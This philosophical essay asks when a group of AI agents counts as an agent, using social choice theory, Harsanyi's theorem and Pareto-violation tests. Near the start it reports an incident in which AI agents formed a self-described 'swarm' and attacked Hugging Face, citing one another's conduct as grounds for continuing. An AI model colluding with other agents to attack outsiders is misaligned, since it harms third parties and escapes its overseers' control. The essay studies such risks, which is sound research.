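# Evidence for group-level agency in multi-agent AI systems

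## What it means for a group to be an agent

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI programs that act in a shared setting and affect one another, for instance by trading, exchanging messages or editing the same code. Researchers in AI safety worry that several simple programs could together form a system with goals that none of them has, and that a developer who checked each program separately would miss this. The worry raises an older question from philosophy and the social sciences about when a group of agents is itself an agent.

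*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) calls this possibility "emergent agency". A group can gain a capability far beyond that of any member. For example, one system that plans research, another that predicts the properties of molecules and another that synthesises chemicals might together run an automated loop that designs dangerous compounds. A group can also acquire a goal. Hammond and colleagues imagine moderation bots on a social network, each with the sole task of raising engagement or filtering out unwanted posts, that together push users' political views in one direction. Their model case is the termite colony. No termite could build a mound alone, and it would be odd to say that a single termite aims to build one, but an observer who attributes that aim to the colony will predict its behaviour well.

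In February 2025, collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models, was mostly speculation. Hammond and colleagues admitted that they knew of no example. The closest they had was a swarm of simple construction robots that built large structures without central control. By August 2026 there were real incidents to examine. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, discusses one in which AI agents at OpenAI coordinated through unintended channels to attack another company, Hugging Face. The agents called themselves a "swarm", and in some of their reasoning they cited what their peers were doing as grounds for continuing. Anderson notes two possible descriptions. Contact with the swarm may have made each agent behave worse, or the swarm may itself have been an agent, and a less well-behaved one than its members. He doesn't choose between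 them. To choose, we need to know what it means for the swarm to be an agent.

### Agents, and groups that qualify

In *Group agency* (2011), the philosophers List and Pettit argue that companies, churches and states really are agents over and above the people who compose them. They define an agent as something that has representational states, which encode how things are; motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be; and a capacity to act on the two together. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) presents these conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient, so anything that meets them all is an agent, whatever it is made of. Philosophers call such a definition functional because it concerns what the states do and leaves open whether anyone feels them. A "belief", in this sense, is any state that tracks the surroundings and steers behaviour accordingly.

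Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the definition with a robot whose only goal is to stand fallen objects upright on a table. It scans for bottles, cups and glasses on their sides, and adjusts its approach and grip to the size, shape and position of each. This ability to pursue the same end by different means as circumstances change, which Pettit calls purposive flexibility, is enough to make the robot an agent. A sunflower that turns with the sun also brings about a regular result, but Pettit denies that it is an agent, because it lacks this flexibility and copes only with changes in the sun's angle.

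Pettit then applies the requirement to groups. Suppose some people on a beach see a child in trouble in the water. None of them can or will attempt a rescue alone, but a human chain is the obvious plan, so they form one and save the child. They have certainly acted together, but Pettit denies that they are a group agent because the group has no procedure for making further plans. Nothing about the group settles what it would have done if there had been a life raft on the beach, or if they had all been out hiking and the child had been on a crumbling cliff edge. One could only guess from what helpful individuals would come up with. A corporation, by contrast, has standing purposes and rules for working out how to pursue them, and these survive changes of staff. So there is a fact, if a rough one, about what it would do if a supplier went bankrupt next week.

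The same definition helps classify other collections that people casually describe as wanting things. A bond market arguably has something like beliefs, since its prices respond to news about inflation and government debt, but it is much harder to identify a goal that the market pursues. Each trader wants a profit, and the price results from their combined trades. No mechanism corrects the traders' course when the price departs from some level that "the market" prefers. A generation fails to meet the definition for a different reason: its members may share many beliefs and wishes, and a pollster can summarise them, but the generation has no way of acting on the summary.

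*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the view of the philosopher Peter French, who attributed a corporation's agency to its internal decision structure, which consists of an organisation chart and rules that turn the intentions and acts of individuals into a corporate decision. Pettit takes a simpler design from Thomas Hobbes, in which the members authorise one spokesperson to decide what the group seeks and thinks and to assign tasks. If the members comply, the group can meet all of List and Pettit's conditions, even though its goals may be exactly the spokesperson's own. A group can therefore be an agent without having any goal foreign to its members, which is easy to forget when studying group agents out of fear of alien goals.

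The members of a group agent also do not need to understand what they are part of. Pettit counts ant colonies and beehives as agents made up of agents. The insects respond more or less mechanically, and together their responses keep the colony going through changes in food, nesting sites and enemies. For human beings he adds a requirement of acquiescence, meaning that people must knowingly go along with their part, even if unwillingly, like a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation. It is unclear whether a language model is more like the ant or the worker in this respect, but this matters less than one might expect, because the colony meets the functional definition without acquiescence.

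### Shared intentions and the predictive view

Another tradition starts from the minds of the members. Fourie summarises its best-known versions, which the beach rescue can illustrate. For John Searle, a rescuer has an intention of the form "we are saving the child", which can't be reduced to a set of "I intend" statements, even with mutual beliefs added. Michael Bratman requires only ordinary individual plans that interlock. Each rescuer plans to play a part in a way that fits the others' plans, and there is no group mind. Margaret Gilbert holds that people who jointly commit themselves to something become a "plural subject", distinct from the individuals involved.

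These accounts and the functional definition pick out different groups. The rescuers share an intention but fail Pettit's test of flexibility, while the ants pass it and presumably share no intentions. The two approaches seem to address different subjects under one name rather than contradict each other, since Searle, Bratman and Gilbert mainly explain what it is to do something together, and List and Pettit mainly explain what it is to be one agent. They also differ in practice when applied to groups of AI systems. A shared-intention account would require establishing that each language model intends anything, and in what sense, before looking at the group.

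The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way around such questions, which he called the "intentional stance". An observer assumes that a system has beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do what would serve those goals, given those beliefs. If the predictions are good, then on Dennett's view the system has beliefs and goals in the only sense that matters. Hammond and colleagues take this approach to emergent goals, ascribing a goal to a group only when doing so helps to predict what it does. An observer can apply this test from outside, without a theory of how the members work internally. But the test is too easy to pass. One can predict a thermostat by assuming that it wants the room at twenty degrees, and few people conclude much from that. The test is informative only when ascribing a goal predicts behaviour better than some rival description, such as a list of the rules that the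 members follow.

In Fourie's judgement, Manuel Velasquez has made the most sustained objection to all of this. He argues that a corporation's actions always originate in its members and that the corporation carries out their intentions, although he grants that it also shapes them. In later work he distinguishes intrinsic intentionality, which a person has because beliefs and purposes literally reside in a conscious mind, from "as-if" intentionality, which we ascribe to a collection of people by analogy or for legal convenience. List, by contrast, treats the agency of firms, courts and states as real, because social scientists represent them as goal-directed and could not otherwise make sense of what they do.

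Velasquez's distinction has some force against the claim that corporations are agents, because the members have conscious minds and the corporation, as far as anyone can tell, does not. It applies poorly to groups of AI systems. If language models are not conscious, then each of them also has only as-if intentionality, and the distinction no longer separates the members from the group. A critic who calls the members of a swarm agents but denies that the swarm is one needs a different argument.

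### Supervenience and reducibility

Stoutland (2008) points out that some actions require a group. An orchestra can perform a Mozart symphony and a parliament can pass a law, but no individual can do either. Some individualists reply that there are no social agents, and that statements about parliaments are only about what individual people do, intend and believe. The two sides tend to repeat their arguments without progress because "it is only the individuals" can mean two things.

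It may mean that the group's state supervenes on its members: the group cannot differ unless something about the members or their relations differs. Write $M$ for everything about the members, $R$ for the relations between them (who hears whom, whose vote counts for what) and $G$ for the state of the group. Supervenience says that two situations with the same $M$ and the same $R$ always have the same $G$, or in other words that

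$$G = f(M, R)$$

for some function $f$. That is a weak claim, and a believer in group agents can accept it. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, for instance, combines the ascription of intentional states to groups with the view that group agency has "individualistic" foundations. The formula does not tell anyone what $f$ is, or whether one could work it out.

Or it may mean that the group's state is reducible, that is, derivable from stated facts about the members. Whether it is reducible depends on which facts are stated. Suppose a committee of five votes three to two for a proposal. The proposal passes if the committee decides by simple majority and fails if it requires four votes. The decision can therefore be derived from the votes and the rule together, but not from the votes alone. Calling the decision "irreducible" is neither true nor false until one specifies which facts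 it is supposed to be irreducible to.

Hammond and colleagues write that a group's objectives "supervene on the individuals' objectives". Read strictly, this is a far stronger claim than the formula above, because it leaves out $R$ and nearly all of $M$. Two teams of bots could have members with identical objectives and still pursue different ends if every bot in one team reads every message, while each bot in the other reads only its neighbour's messages.

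Gilbert (2001), in *Collective preferences, obligations, and rational choice*, asks whether a group can have a preference that does not reduce to its members' personal preferences. Her example is someone whose ideal walk would follow rougher paths than "we prefer as a family". She adds that every member of a family could prefer something other than what the family prefers. Suppose that the father likes rough ground, the mother likes the coast and the daughter would rather stay at home, but years ago they settled on well-marked woodland paths. Nobody could derive the family's preference from these three personal preferences alone, but it may well be derivable once we include what each member is willing to put up with and the history of the arrangement.

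### Three questions to keep apart

A report that a group of AI systems has done something none of its members would do raises three questions.

1. Does the group have a property that its members lack?
2. Does that property resist derivation from facts about the members, and if so, from which facts?
3. Is it the kind of property that makes something an agent?

For a traffic jam, the answer is yes only to the first question. A jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards, so it has a direction of travel that no car in it has. But one can compute its movement from how drivers brake and accelerate in response to the car ahead. The jam doesn't represent the road or prefer one stretch of it to another, and nobody thinks it has aims.

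Hobbes's company with its single spokesperson, by contrast, is an agent even though its goals may be the same as one member's, and anyone who knows that member and the arrangement can derive them. The ant colony has capacities that no ant has and qualifies as an agent on Pettit's view. Whether its goals can be derived from facts about the ants depends on which facts are supplied. Knowing what individual ants are after helps very little, but knowing how each ant responds to other ants and to the ground might be enough. Evidence on one of these questions is often no evidence on the others. Much of the excitement about emergence comes from people treating a yes to the first question as a yes to the third.

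### Preferences, utilities and aggregation rules

Defining what it would mean for a group to go against its members requires a few terms from decision theory and from social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into collective ones. An agent prefers x to y if it ranks x above y as something to bring about. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. When outcomes are uncertain, an option's expected utility is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and an agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest total. Utilities have no natural unit, so a utility of 5 for one agent and 2 for another does not by itself show that the first agent cares more.

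An aggregation rule is a fixed rule that takes the preferences of all members and returns one preference for the group. Suppose that three scheduling programs must agree on a day for a meeting, with these utilities:

| | Monday | Tuesday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Program B | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Program C | 0 | 2 | −1 |

Majority rule favours Tuesday over Monday by two to one. A rule that adds up the utilities, which assumes that the three scales are comparable, favours Monday by 5 to 4, and a rule that always follows Program A also favours Monday. The group's preference therefore depends on the rule, even when its members stay the same. Most groups of language models have no written rule of this kind; they exchange messages until they produce an output. A researcher who describes such a group by an aggregation rule is fitting a model to it, possibly a poor one.

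Every program prefers Monday to Sunday, and so does the group under each of the three rules. The rules all satisfy the Pareto condition, also known as the unanimity condition, which says that if every member prefers x to y, the group prefers x to y. A standing order to always meet on Sunday would violate it. In a Pareto violation, the group chooses y over x although every member prefers x, which can look like a sign that the group has a will of its own.

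## The unanimity test and what a violation shows

Suppose that three purchasing agents, each of them a language model, all rank supplier x above supplier y, and the team they form signs a contract with y. One might infer that the team has a will of its own. Set out in steps, the inference runs as follows:

1. The group's choices reveal a preference that belongs to the group.
2. A preference that merely combined the members' preferences would respect unanimity.
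3. Every member prefers x to y, but the group chooses y.
4. So the group's preference does not merely combine its members' preferences.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't show that the group is an agent. That would require the further premise that anything with a preference of this kind is an agent, which is false on List and Pettit's definition. Suppose a human manager ordered the three programs to sign with y. Nobody could derive the team's choice from its members' preferences, but the goal would be the manager's, and the team would be a tool. To show that the team itself meets the definition, one would need other evidence, for instance that it would look for another way to buy from y if y's website went down. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) makes a related complaint that some research on collective behaviour measures emergence without any criterion for when a collective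 agent exists.

A Pareto violation also requires more than a choice that no member would have made. An ordinary compromise can produce such a choice, as it may have in Gilbert's family. Suppose three people each value their own favourite walk at 10, the other two's favourites at 0 and a woodland path at 6. A rule that adds up utilities selects the woodland path, which totals 18 against 10 for each favourite, although it is nobody's first choice. This is not a violation, because no alternative is better for all three.

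### Harsanyi's theorem

The premise that a mere combination respects unanimity has a well-known theorem behind it. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members all maximise expected utility, and supposed that the group's own preference also has this form. Write $u_i$ for the utility function of member $i$ and $U$ for the group's. The options include lotteries, such as a coin toss between two outcomes. Harsanyi added one condition, Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too. It follows that

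$$U = \sum_i w_i u_i + c$$

for some fixed weights $w_i$ and a constant $c$. Once we know the weights, the members' utilities settle everything about how the group ranks its options.

It is not obvious why such a modest condition should force the group to add. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas most (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ann values an apple at $a$ and Bob values a strawberry at $s$. Give the outcome in which both get coconuts a group utility of 0, and compare two coin tosses. In one, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the other, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, and Bob has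 an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut either way. Both are indifferent, so the group must be indifferent as well, and therefore

$$U(\text{apple, strawberry}) = U(\text{apple, coconut}) + U(\text{coconut, strawberry}).$$

That gives the sum. To find Ann's weight, we consider only outcomes where Bob gets a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery that gives her a banana with probability $a$ and a coconut otherwise. So the group's utility for "apple, coconut" is $a$ times its utility for "banana, coconut", and its utility for "banana, coconut" is Ann's weight. The same reasoning gives Bob's weight.

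Pareto indifference does not determine the signs of the weights. A one-member group with $U = -u_1$ satisfies it, because the group is indifferent whenever the member is, even though the group's preferences are the reverse of the member's. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, identify conditions that rule this out. If the group ranks x at least as high as y whenever every member does, no weight is negative. If the group also strictly prefers x whenever at least one member does and none prefers y, every weight is positive. The ordinary Pareto condition, which applies only when every member strictly prefers x to y, also gives weights that are non-negative and not all zero, provided that there is at least one pair of options on which all members share the same strict preference.

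A Pareto violation, in which a group prefers y to x although every member gets more utility from x, shows that the group is not maximising any non-negative weighted sum of its members' utilities. If no weight is negative, each term of the sum is at least as large for x as for y, so the sum cannot be larger for y.

Harsanyi wanted a foundation for utilitarian ethics. He adopted the unanimity condition as an expression of individualism, to exclude what he called "the separate interests of a superindividual state" (quoted in Gustafsson and Kowalczyk). Using unanimity as a test for group agents reverses his reasoning, because it treats a violation as a trace of such interests. A violation shows only that $U$ isn't a non-negative weighted sum of the members' utilities. $U$ could be many other things, including $-u_1$, which represents spite toward a member but is derived entirely from that member's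 utility.

Violations also differ in size. Here, a violation is any case in which the group prefers y to x although no member does. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that, under mild technical conditions, the distance from $U$ to the nearest non-negative weighted sum is exactly half the largest violation. One of his examples, with numbers added, has three outcomes A, B and C. One member cares only that A happens and the other cares only that it doesn't, so both are indifferent between B and C. The group assigns 0 to A, 0.8 to B and 1 to C, so it prefers C to B by 0.2 although neither member does. The best-fitting weighted sum assigns 0, 0.9 and 0.9, which differs from the group's utilities by at most 0.1. If the group assigned 0 to B instead, the violation would be as large as the group's whole range of utilities, and no weighted sum would fit better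 than a constant 0.5. Language models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so for groups of them a graded measure seems more sensible than a pass-or-fail verdict. The measure is meaningful only as a fraction of the group's range, because the units of $U$ are arbitrary.

### Outcomes that nobody selects

The premise that a group's choices reveal a preference looks harmless, but it fails in one of the simplest models of interaction. Suppose that two AI agents share a server. Each can limit its requests (cooperate) or flood the server (defect), with these utilities for A and B:

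| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3 each.

Nothing in the pair selects (1, 1) or steers towards it. Each agent picks its own action, and the outcome follows from the two utility functions and the rules of the game. An observer who recorded only the outcomes would nevertheless report that the pair chose (1, 1) over (3, 3), against the unanimous preference of its members. We can test whether the pair prefers (1, 1) by offering the agents a binding contract under which they either both cooperate or both defect. Both will agree to cooperate, so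 the supposed group preference disappears when the pair can choose directly between the two outcomes. Overfishing and arms races have a similar structure, and I expect systems of self-interested AI agents to produce violations of this kind often, without any group agent.

Members' choices can also differ from their preferences. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) describes an electorate that unanimously elects a candidate because many voters who prefer someone else vote strategically. Some of them may even rank the winner last. So members' votes and what they tell one another inside the group can't establish that they all prefer x to y. One could question each agent alone beforehand, but interaction may change what the agents want. Suppose each agent in the swarm that attacked Hugging Face would have refused to take part if asked alone, but had come to favour the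 attack by the time it joined. Then, however alarming the change in the members was, the swarm acted in line with their preferences at the time, so there was no Pareto violation.

One might object that the two agents on the server have no procedure for deciding anything together, and that a group with a procedure would make a better test. Take a committee of three with these rankings:

| | Best | | | Worst |
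|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | x | y | b | a |
| Member 2 | a | x | y | b |
| Member 3 | b | a | x | y |

All three members of the committee prefer x to y. The committee votes on two options at a time and keeps the winner. In the first vote, a beats x with the votes of members 2 and 3. Then b beats a with the votes of members 1 and 3, and y beats b with the votes of members 1 and 2. The committee has chosen y by a sequence of fair majority votes, though every member would rather have x.

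*Unanimity Overruled* (Nehring, Pivato and Puppe, 2013) explains how this happens, using the same set of rankings with other labels. The three votes put y over b, b over a and a over x, which together place y over x. Each member lost one of the votes, so no member accepts all the premises behind the committee's conclusion. A violation needs at least four options. With only three, two majority decisions would have to force the reversal, but any two majorities share at least one member, who would accept whatever follows from both decisions.

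The result also depends on the order of the votes. The committee could bring up the four options in twelve different orders, and only the order above ends in y. Five end in a, three in b and three in x. If the committee votes on x and y alone, x wins by three to nil. The committee's apparent preference for y was a product of the agenda. The majorities form a cycle in which a beats x, x beats b and b beats a, so the committee doesn't have the consistent ranking that Harsanyi's theorem requires of a group.

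The example also assumes that members vote sincerely at every stage. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, considers voters who look ahead, and finds that agendas which eliminate options one at a time never lead such voters to an outcome that everyone likes less than some alternative, although some other agendas can. In the committee above, member 3 would see that b would lose to y in the last round. Since member 3 prefers a to y, they would vote for a over b in the second round, and a would then beat y. The violation therefore required members who could not see two votes ahead, which is roughly the opposite of what we would expect from a sophisticated collective mind.

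This suggests also checking whether the choice is stable. If a team of language models has chosen y over x, one can run it again with the agents speaking in a different order, the proposals coming up in a different sequence, or the irrelevant options removed. The committee reaches y by only one route in twelve, whereas a team that reaches it by many different routes shows something like the purposive flexibility that Pettit requires of an agent.

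### Combining rules that override unanimity

Stability is not enough, however, because some rules override unanimity in a perfectly stable way. Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Welfarist Control Design*, discuss automatic controllers that share out a scarce resource, such as the capacity of a power grid among households with solar panels. Suppose that such a controller serves two households and tries to make their costs as equal as possible. It measures inequality by the Gini index, which for two costs $p$ and $q$ is

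$$G = \frac{|p - q|}{2(p + q)}.$$

One plan costs the two households 1 and 2, and the other costs them 3 each. The inequality index is 1/6 for the cheaper plan and 0 for the more expensive one, so the controller picks the plan that is worse for both households. It will do so every time, regardless of the order of the plans or what other plans are available. Hall and colleagues note that several other common measures of inequality, including the coefficient of variation and the Hoover index, give the same ranking.

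Yet the controller's objective depends only on the members' costs, so anyone who knows the two costs can compute what it will do. A preference can therefore combine only what the members care about and still violate unanimity. This can happen with a mixed objective as well as with the extreme case of a pure Gini objective. If the controller minimises total cost plus $k$ times the Gini index, the cheap plan scores $3 + k/6$ and the expensive plan scores 6, so the controller picks the expensive plan when $k$ is above 18. Setting $k$ that high is a poor design decision, but it does not create a group with interests of its own.

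A defender of the argument could answer that "merely combines" should cover only rules that respect unanimity. The premise is then true by definition, but the conclusion is trivial, because the violation already showed that the group doesn't use such a rule. The defender could instead mean a non-negative weighted sum. This reading is more interesting because Harsanyi's theorem gives it some content, but the group could still follow the Gini index or any other formula in the members' costs. Mongin's own objection to the Pareto principle is different. He argues that a group may have good grounds to override members who agree for different reasons.

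Violations can also arise by accident, when someone fits a simple model to a set of preferences. Developers train many language models using a reward model, a program that scores responses and is fitted to people's comparisons between pairs of responses. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's numerical features, the standard fitting methods can give the lower score to a response that every person prefers.

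The counterexample uses two features, $p$ and $q$. Some voters score a response by $p + q$, and the rest score it by $-p$. The two camps disagree about three responses that lie far apart, and those disagreements dominate the fit. With the right numbers of voters in each camp, the best-fitting reward depends almost entirely on $p$. Both camps score a response at (−0.01, 0.02) 0.01 higher than one at (0, 0), but its fitted reward is about 0.01 lower.

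Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity violations can also occur in richer models, including rewards that are polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with limits on their size and parameters. They let the "voters" be principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, so a response could be both less helpful and more toxic than another and still get the higher reward. In another example, there is only one voter. If the size of the reward model's weights is limited, the best fit to that person's comparisons can contradict the person, because it gets the large differences right and a small one wrong. This contradiction is not evidence that the reward model has interests separate from those of its only voter. A better fitting method can also reduce the number of violations, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear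 Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports fewer for one algorithm than for the standard linear model.

The same thing could happen to a researcher who studies a group of AI agents. If the researcher infers the group's utility function by fitting a model to a sample of its choices, and the model is too simple, the fitted function may violate unanimity even though the group does not.

### How often the test can apply

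Besides raising false alarms, the unanimity test misses a great deal, because it applies only where the members agree, and members of a large and varied group rarely do.

Social choice theorists often calculate with an "impartial culture", which *Winning in the Limit* (2026) defines as one in which each voter's ranking is an independent random draw from all possible rankings. For any pair of options, each of $n$ members then prefers x with probability 1/2. All of them prefer x with probability $2^{-n}$, and all of them prefer y with the same probability, so they agree with probability

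$$2 \cdot 2^{-n} = 2^{1-n}.$$

If members' preferences are independent and random, the chance that all of them agree on a given pair of options is 1 in 4 for three members and 1 in 512 for ten. Ten members with ten options have 45 pairs to compare and can expect fewer than 0.1 unanimous pairs. They would need 33 options to expect one. A group of ten with goals thoroughly alien to its members' would therefore pass the test on nearly every pair, because the test only applies where members are unanimous. Real preferences aren't independent and random, but unanimity still generally becomes rarer as groups grow. Hollender and Kraiczy make the same point about human raters.

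The test never applies if two members have exactly opposed interests. When two trading programs bargain over a price, for example, each may gain exactly what the other loses, so they never both prefer the same option. The group could then have any goal, such as using as much electricity as possible, without violating the ordinary Pareto condition. De Meyer and Mongin give an abstract example of this. Pareto indifference is more useful here. Both programs are indifferent between two deals at the same price, so if the pair keeps settling on the one that uses more electricity, something other than their utilities is determining the choice, though it could be just a default setting.

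Harsanyi's formula has a similar problem when there are few options. Fitting it to $m$ options means solving $m$ equations, one for each option, whose unknowns are the $n$ weights and the constant. If $m$ is at most $n + 1$, and the members' utilities don't happen to line up in some special way, there is always a solution. With ten members and eleven options, then, every possible group utility function fits the formula unless we restrict the signs of the weights.

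A small case shows how much the signs matter:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Member 2 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Group | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The group wants C, which is a poor result for both members. The formula fits perfectly with a weight of −1/8 on each member and a constant of 1.25. Comparing A, B and C with one another will never reveal a violation, because the members disagree about every pair. Including lotteries does reveal one, since a coin toss between A and B is worth 5 to each member and C is worth only 1, yet the group prefers C to the coin toss. More generally, De Meyer and Mongin's result implies that if no set of non-negative weights fits the group, there is some pair of lotteries on which the group goes against its members, at least in the broad sense that it prefers an option that none of them prefers. Using lotteries in this way requires treating both the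 members and the group as maximisers of expected utility, which is a substantial assumption for language models.

The unanimity test is more promising for groups of AI agents that are copies of one model, since copies should agree much more often than unrelated agents. Suppose that on some question each of ten copies gives the model's usual answer 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All ten then agree about 60 per cent of the time, roughly 300 times as often as under random rankings. If the copies have identical utilities, every weighted sum with non-negative weights that are not all zero ranks the options exactly as each copy does, so any reversal of that ranking by the group is a violation and is easy to spot.

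Copies agree only about some things, though. They may all give the same answer about which of two reports is better, yet still compete if each is told to finish its own job first. Two copies on the shared server would face the prisoner's dilemma like any other pair. A violation is easier to detect among copies, but all the same innocent explanations could still apply.

Finally, a group can be an agent and pass the test every time. In Hobbes's company with a single spokesperson, $U = u_1$, since the spokesperson has a weight of 1 and everyone else has a weight of 0. If every member prefers x to y, then so does the spokesperson, and the company chooses x. A firm that tracks its surroundings and plans flexibly, all to maximise the sum of its members' utilities, would also be an agent by List and Pettit's definition and would never commit a Pareto violation. Some work on composite agents requires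 every part to endorse what the whole does, so a violation would count against agency. On the functional definition, however, a Pareto violation is neither necessary for group agency, as the company shows, nor sufficient for it, as the two agents on the server show.

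## Agreement for different reasons

The committee that chose y depended on the order of its votes, and the controller that equalised costs had an odd objective. A group can also overrule all of its members in a more ordinary way, by deciding on their reasons instead of their conclusions. Suppose that three AI agents review a software update. All of them accept that it should go out only if it is safe (p), users need it (q) and it fits the budget (r). They judge as follows:

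| | p | q | r | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Agent B | yes | no | yes | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | |

Each agent rejects a different premise and therefore opposes the release, but each premise wins by two votes to one. If the group votes on the premises and draws the conclusion from the results, it releases an update that all its members oppose.

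In *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, Nehring (2005) describes the same pattern in a panel of three judges, who must award damages if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent and thereby caused harm. He adds that the pattern violates the Pareto principle only if the judges care only about the final decision. A judge who also cares about the precedent the panel sets on negligence might be content with the overall result.

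The agents' final verdicts don't determine the group's decision. Suppose agent A changes its mind about safety and now accepts only q. Then p loses by two votes to one, and the group holds the update back. All three agents opposed the release both before and after the change, so the same verdicts led to opposite decisions, and no rule that takes only the verdicts as input could produce both. The decision is still reducible to the agents' nine judgments on the premises together with the voting rule, because these always determine it.

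### Nehring's general result

Requiring more than a simple majority can avoid such cases. When three premises must all hold, it is enough to require that more than two thirds of the members support each one. Fewer than a third then reject each premise, so the objectors together cannot include everyone, and at least one member accepts all three premises and supports the release. With $K$ premises, each needs support from more than $1 - 1/K$ of the members.

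Requiring a high share of votes to accept each premise can block a conclusion that every agent supports, if any one premise is enough to justify it. Suppose any one of three defects would justify recalling a product, and each of three agents sees a different defect. All three agents want a recall, but each defect gets only one vote, so the group accepts none of them and doesn't recall the product.

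The problem can be worse when a decision requires some but not all of the premises. Suppose that three agents fund a project if it meets at least two of four criteria. If one vote is enough to accept a criterion, three agents who each accept a different one will all oppose the project, but the group will accept three criteria and fund it. If a criterion needs two or three votes, the group can reject a project that every agent wants to fund. For example, if one agent accepts criteria 1 and 2, another accepts 1 and 3, and the last accepts 1 and 4, only criterion 1 passes. Setting different thresholds for different criteria doesn't help, and neither does giving some agents more votes than others. Nehring proves that the only rule that never overrules a unanimous conclusion here is a dictatorship, in which the group always follows the same member.

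His general theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions that depend on yes-or-no premises. It assumes that:

- members may accept any combination of premises;
- the group settles each premise separately, and adopts any unanimous view of it;
- extra support for a premise never makes the group less likely to accept it;
- accepting a further premise never turns a yes into a no.

Suppose also that no single premise is necessary or sufficient for a yes. If the decision depends on five or more premises, every non-dictatorial rule overrules a unanimous conclusion for some combination of judgments. With fewer premises there are exceptions. For example, majority voting never overrules a unanimous conclusion when a yes requires two out of three premises. If some premise is necessary or sufficient, non-dictatorial rules can avoid the problem more often, as the software update shows, although for some of these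 decisions one member has to settle a premise alone.

The theorem shows that an overruling can happen, but not that it happens often. If the three reviewing agents decided each premise by tossing a coin, only 6 of the 512 possible cases, or about 1.2 per cent, would have every premise pass while all three agents opposed the release.

Specialisation can lead a group to a decision that all its members oppose. In an example that Nehring takes from Dietrich and List, two members each decide a different premise. Suppose a safety agent finds an update safe but too expensive, while a budget agent finds it affordable but unsafe. Both oppose the release, yet the update goes out because each agent approved the item it was responsible for. Under the theorem's assumptions, this can happen whenever the groups that settle two premises have no members in common. A team of language models that gives each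 check to a different agent has this structure, so an occasional Pareto violation would be unsurprising.

The natural assumption to give up is that the group settles each premise separately. The group could look at every consistent package of judgments, conclusion included, and choose the one whose least popular judgment has the most support. This rule never overrules a unanimous conclusion, but when members change their minds about one premise, the group's finding on another can reverse. Suppose seven judges award damages only if there was both a duty and negligence. Two accept both premises, two accept only negligence, one accepts only the duty and two accept neither. Under the rule, the group finds negligence but no duty. If the last two judges then come to accept the duty, the group finds a duty but no negligence, although nobody has changed their mind about negligence. Nehring thinks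 this looks like an after-the-fact rationalisation, which seems right.

Groups that work with probabilities run into the same conflict. For example, two investors share equally in a project that returns ten times the stake if two independent conditions both hold, and nothing otherwise. The project is worth funding only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. The investors want the same thing and disagree only about how likely each condition is. One gives the conditions probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the other gives them 10 and 90. Each puts the chance of success at 9 per cent and declines. If the pair averages the estimates for each condition, it gets 50 per cent for each and 25 per cent for the project, so it invests.

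A geometric mean would have helped here. Multiplying the two estimates for each condition and taking the square root gives 30 per cent, which makes the project's chance 9 per cent. But Nehring constructs a decision for which no such fix exists, illustrated here with added numbers. A project succeeds if both conditions hold in at least one of three pairs, and all six conditions are independent. Each of three members gives a 90 per cent chance to each condition in one pair, a different pair for each member, and 10 per cent to every other condition. Each member then puts the project's chance of success at about 81 per cent. If the estimates are rearranged so that each member's two 90s fall in different pairs, each member's figure drops to about 18 per cent.

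In both arrangements, every condition gets 90 per cent from one member and 10 per cent from the other two. A rule that combines the estimates for each condition separately and ignores who gave them therefore gives the same six group probabilities, and the same decision, in both. If the threshold for funding the project is 50 per cent, all the members favour funding it in one arrangement and all oppose it in the other, so the group's decision goes against all its members in one of them.

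### The duel

The investors had a common goal, but Mongin considers people who agree on a choice even though their beliefs and goals are both opposed. In his example, a poor country is considering a bridge to a richer and more modern neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life to disappear and expect the bridge to end it. The rest treasure the old way of life, but they also want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience and change nothing important. Mongin uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases like this, where the members share a preference but not the reasons for it.

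Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the best-known example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel that one of them will not survive. For each of them winning is worth 1, no duel is worth 0 and losing is worth −5, so fighting makes sense for a man who puts his chance of winning above five sixths. Each puts it at 85 per cent and expects

$$0.85 \times 1 + 0.15 \times (-5) = 0.10.$$

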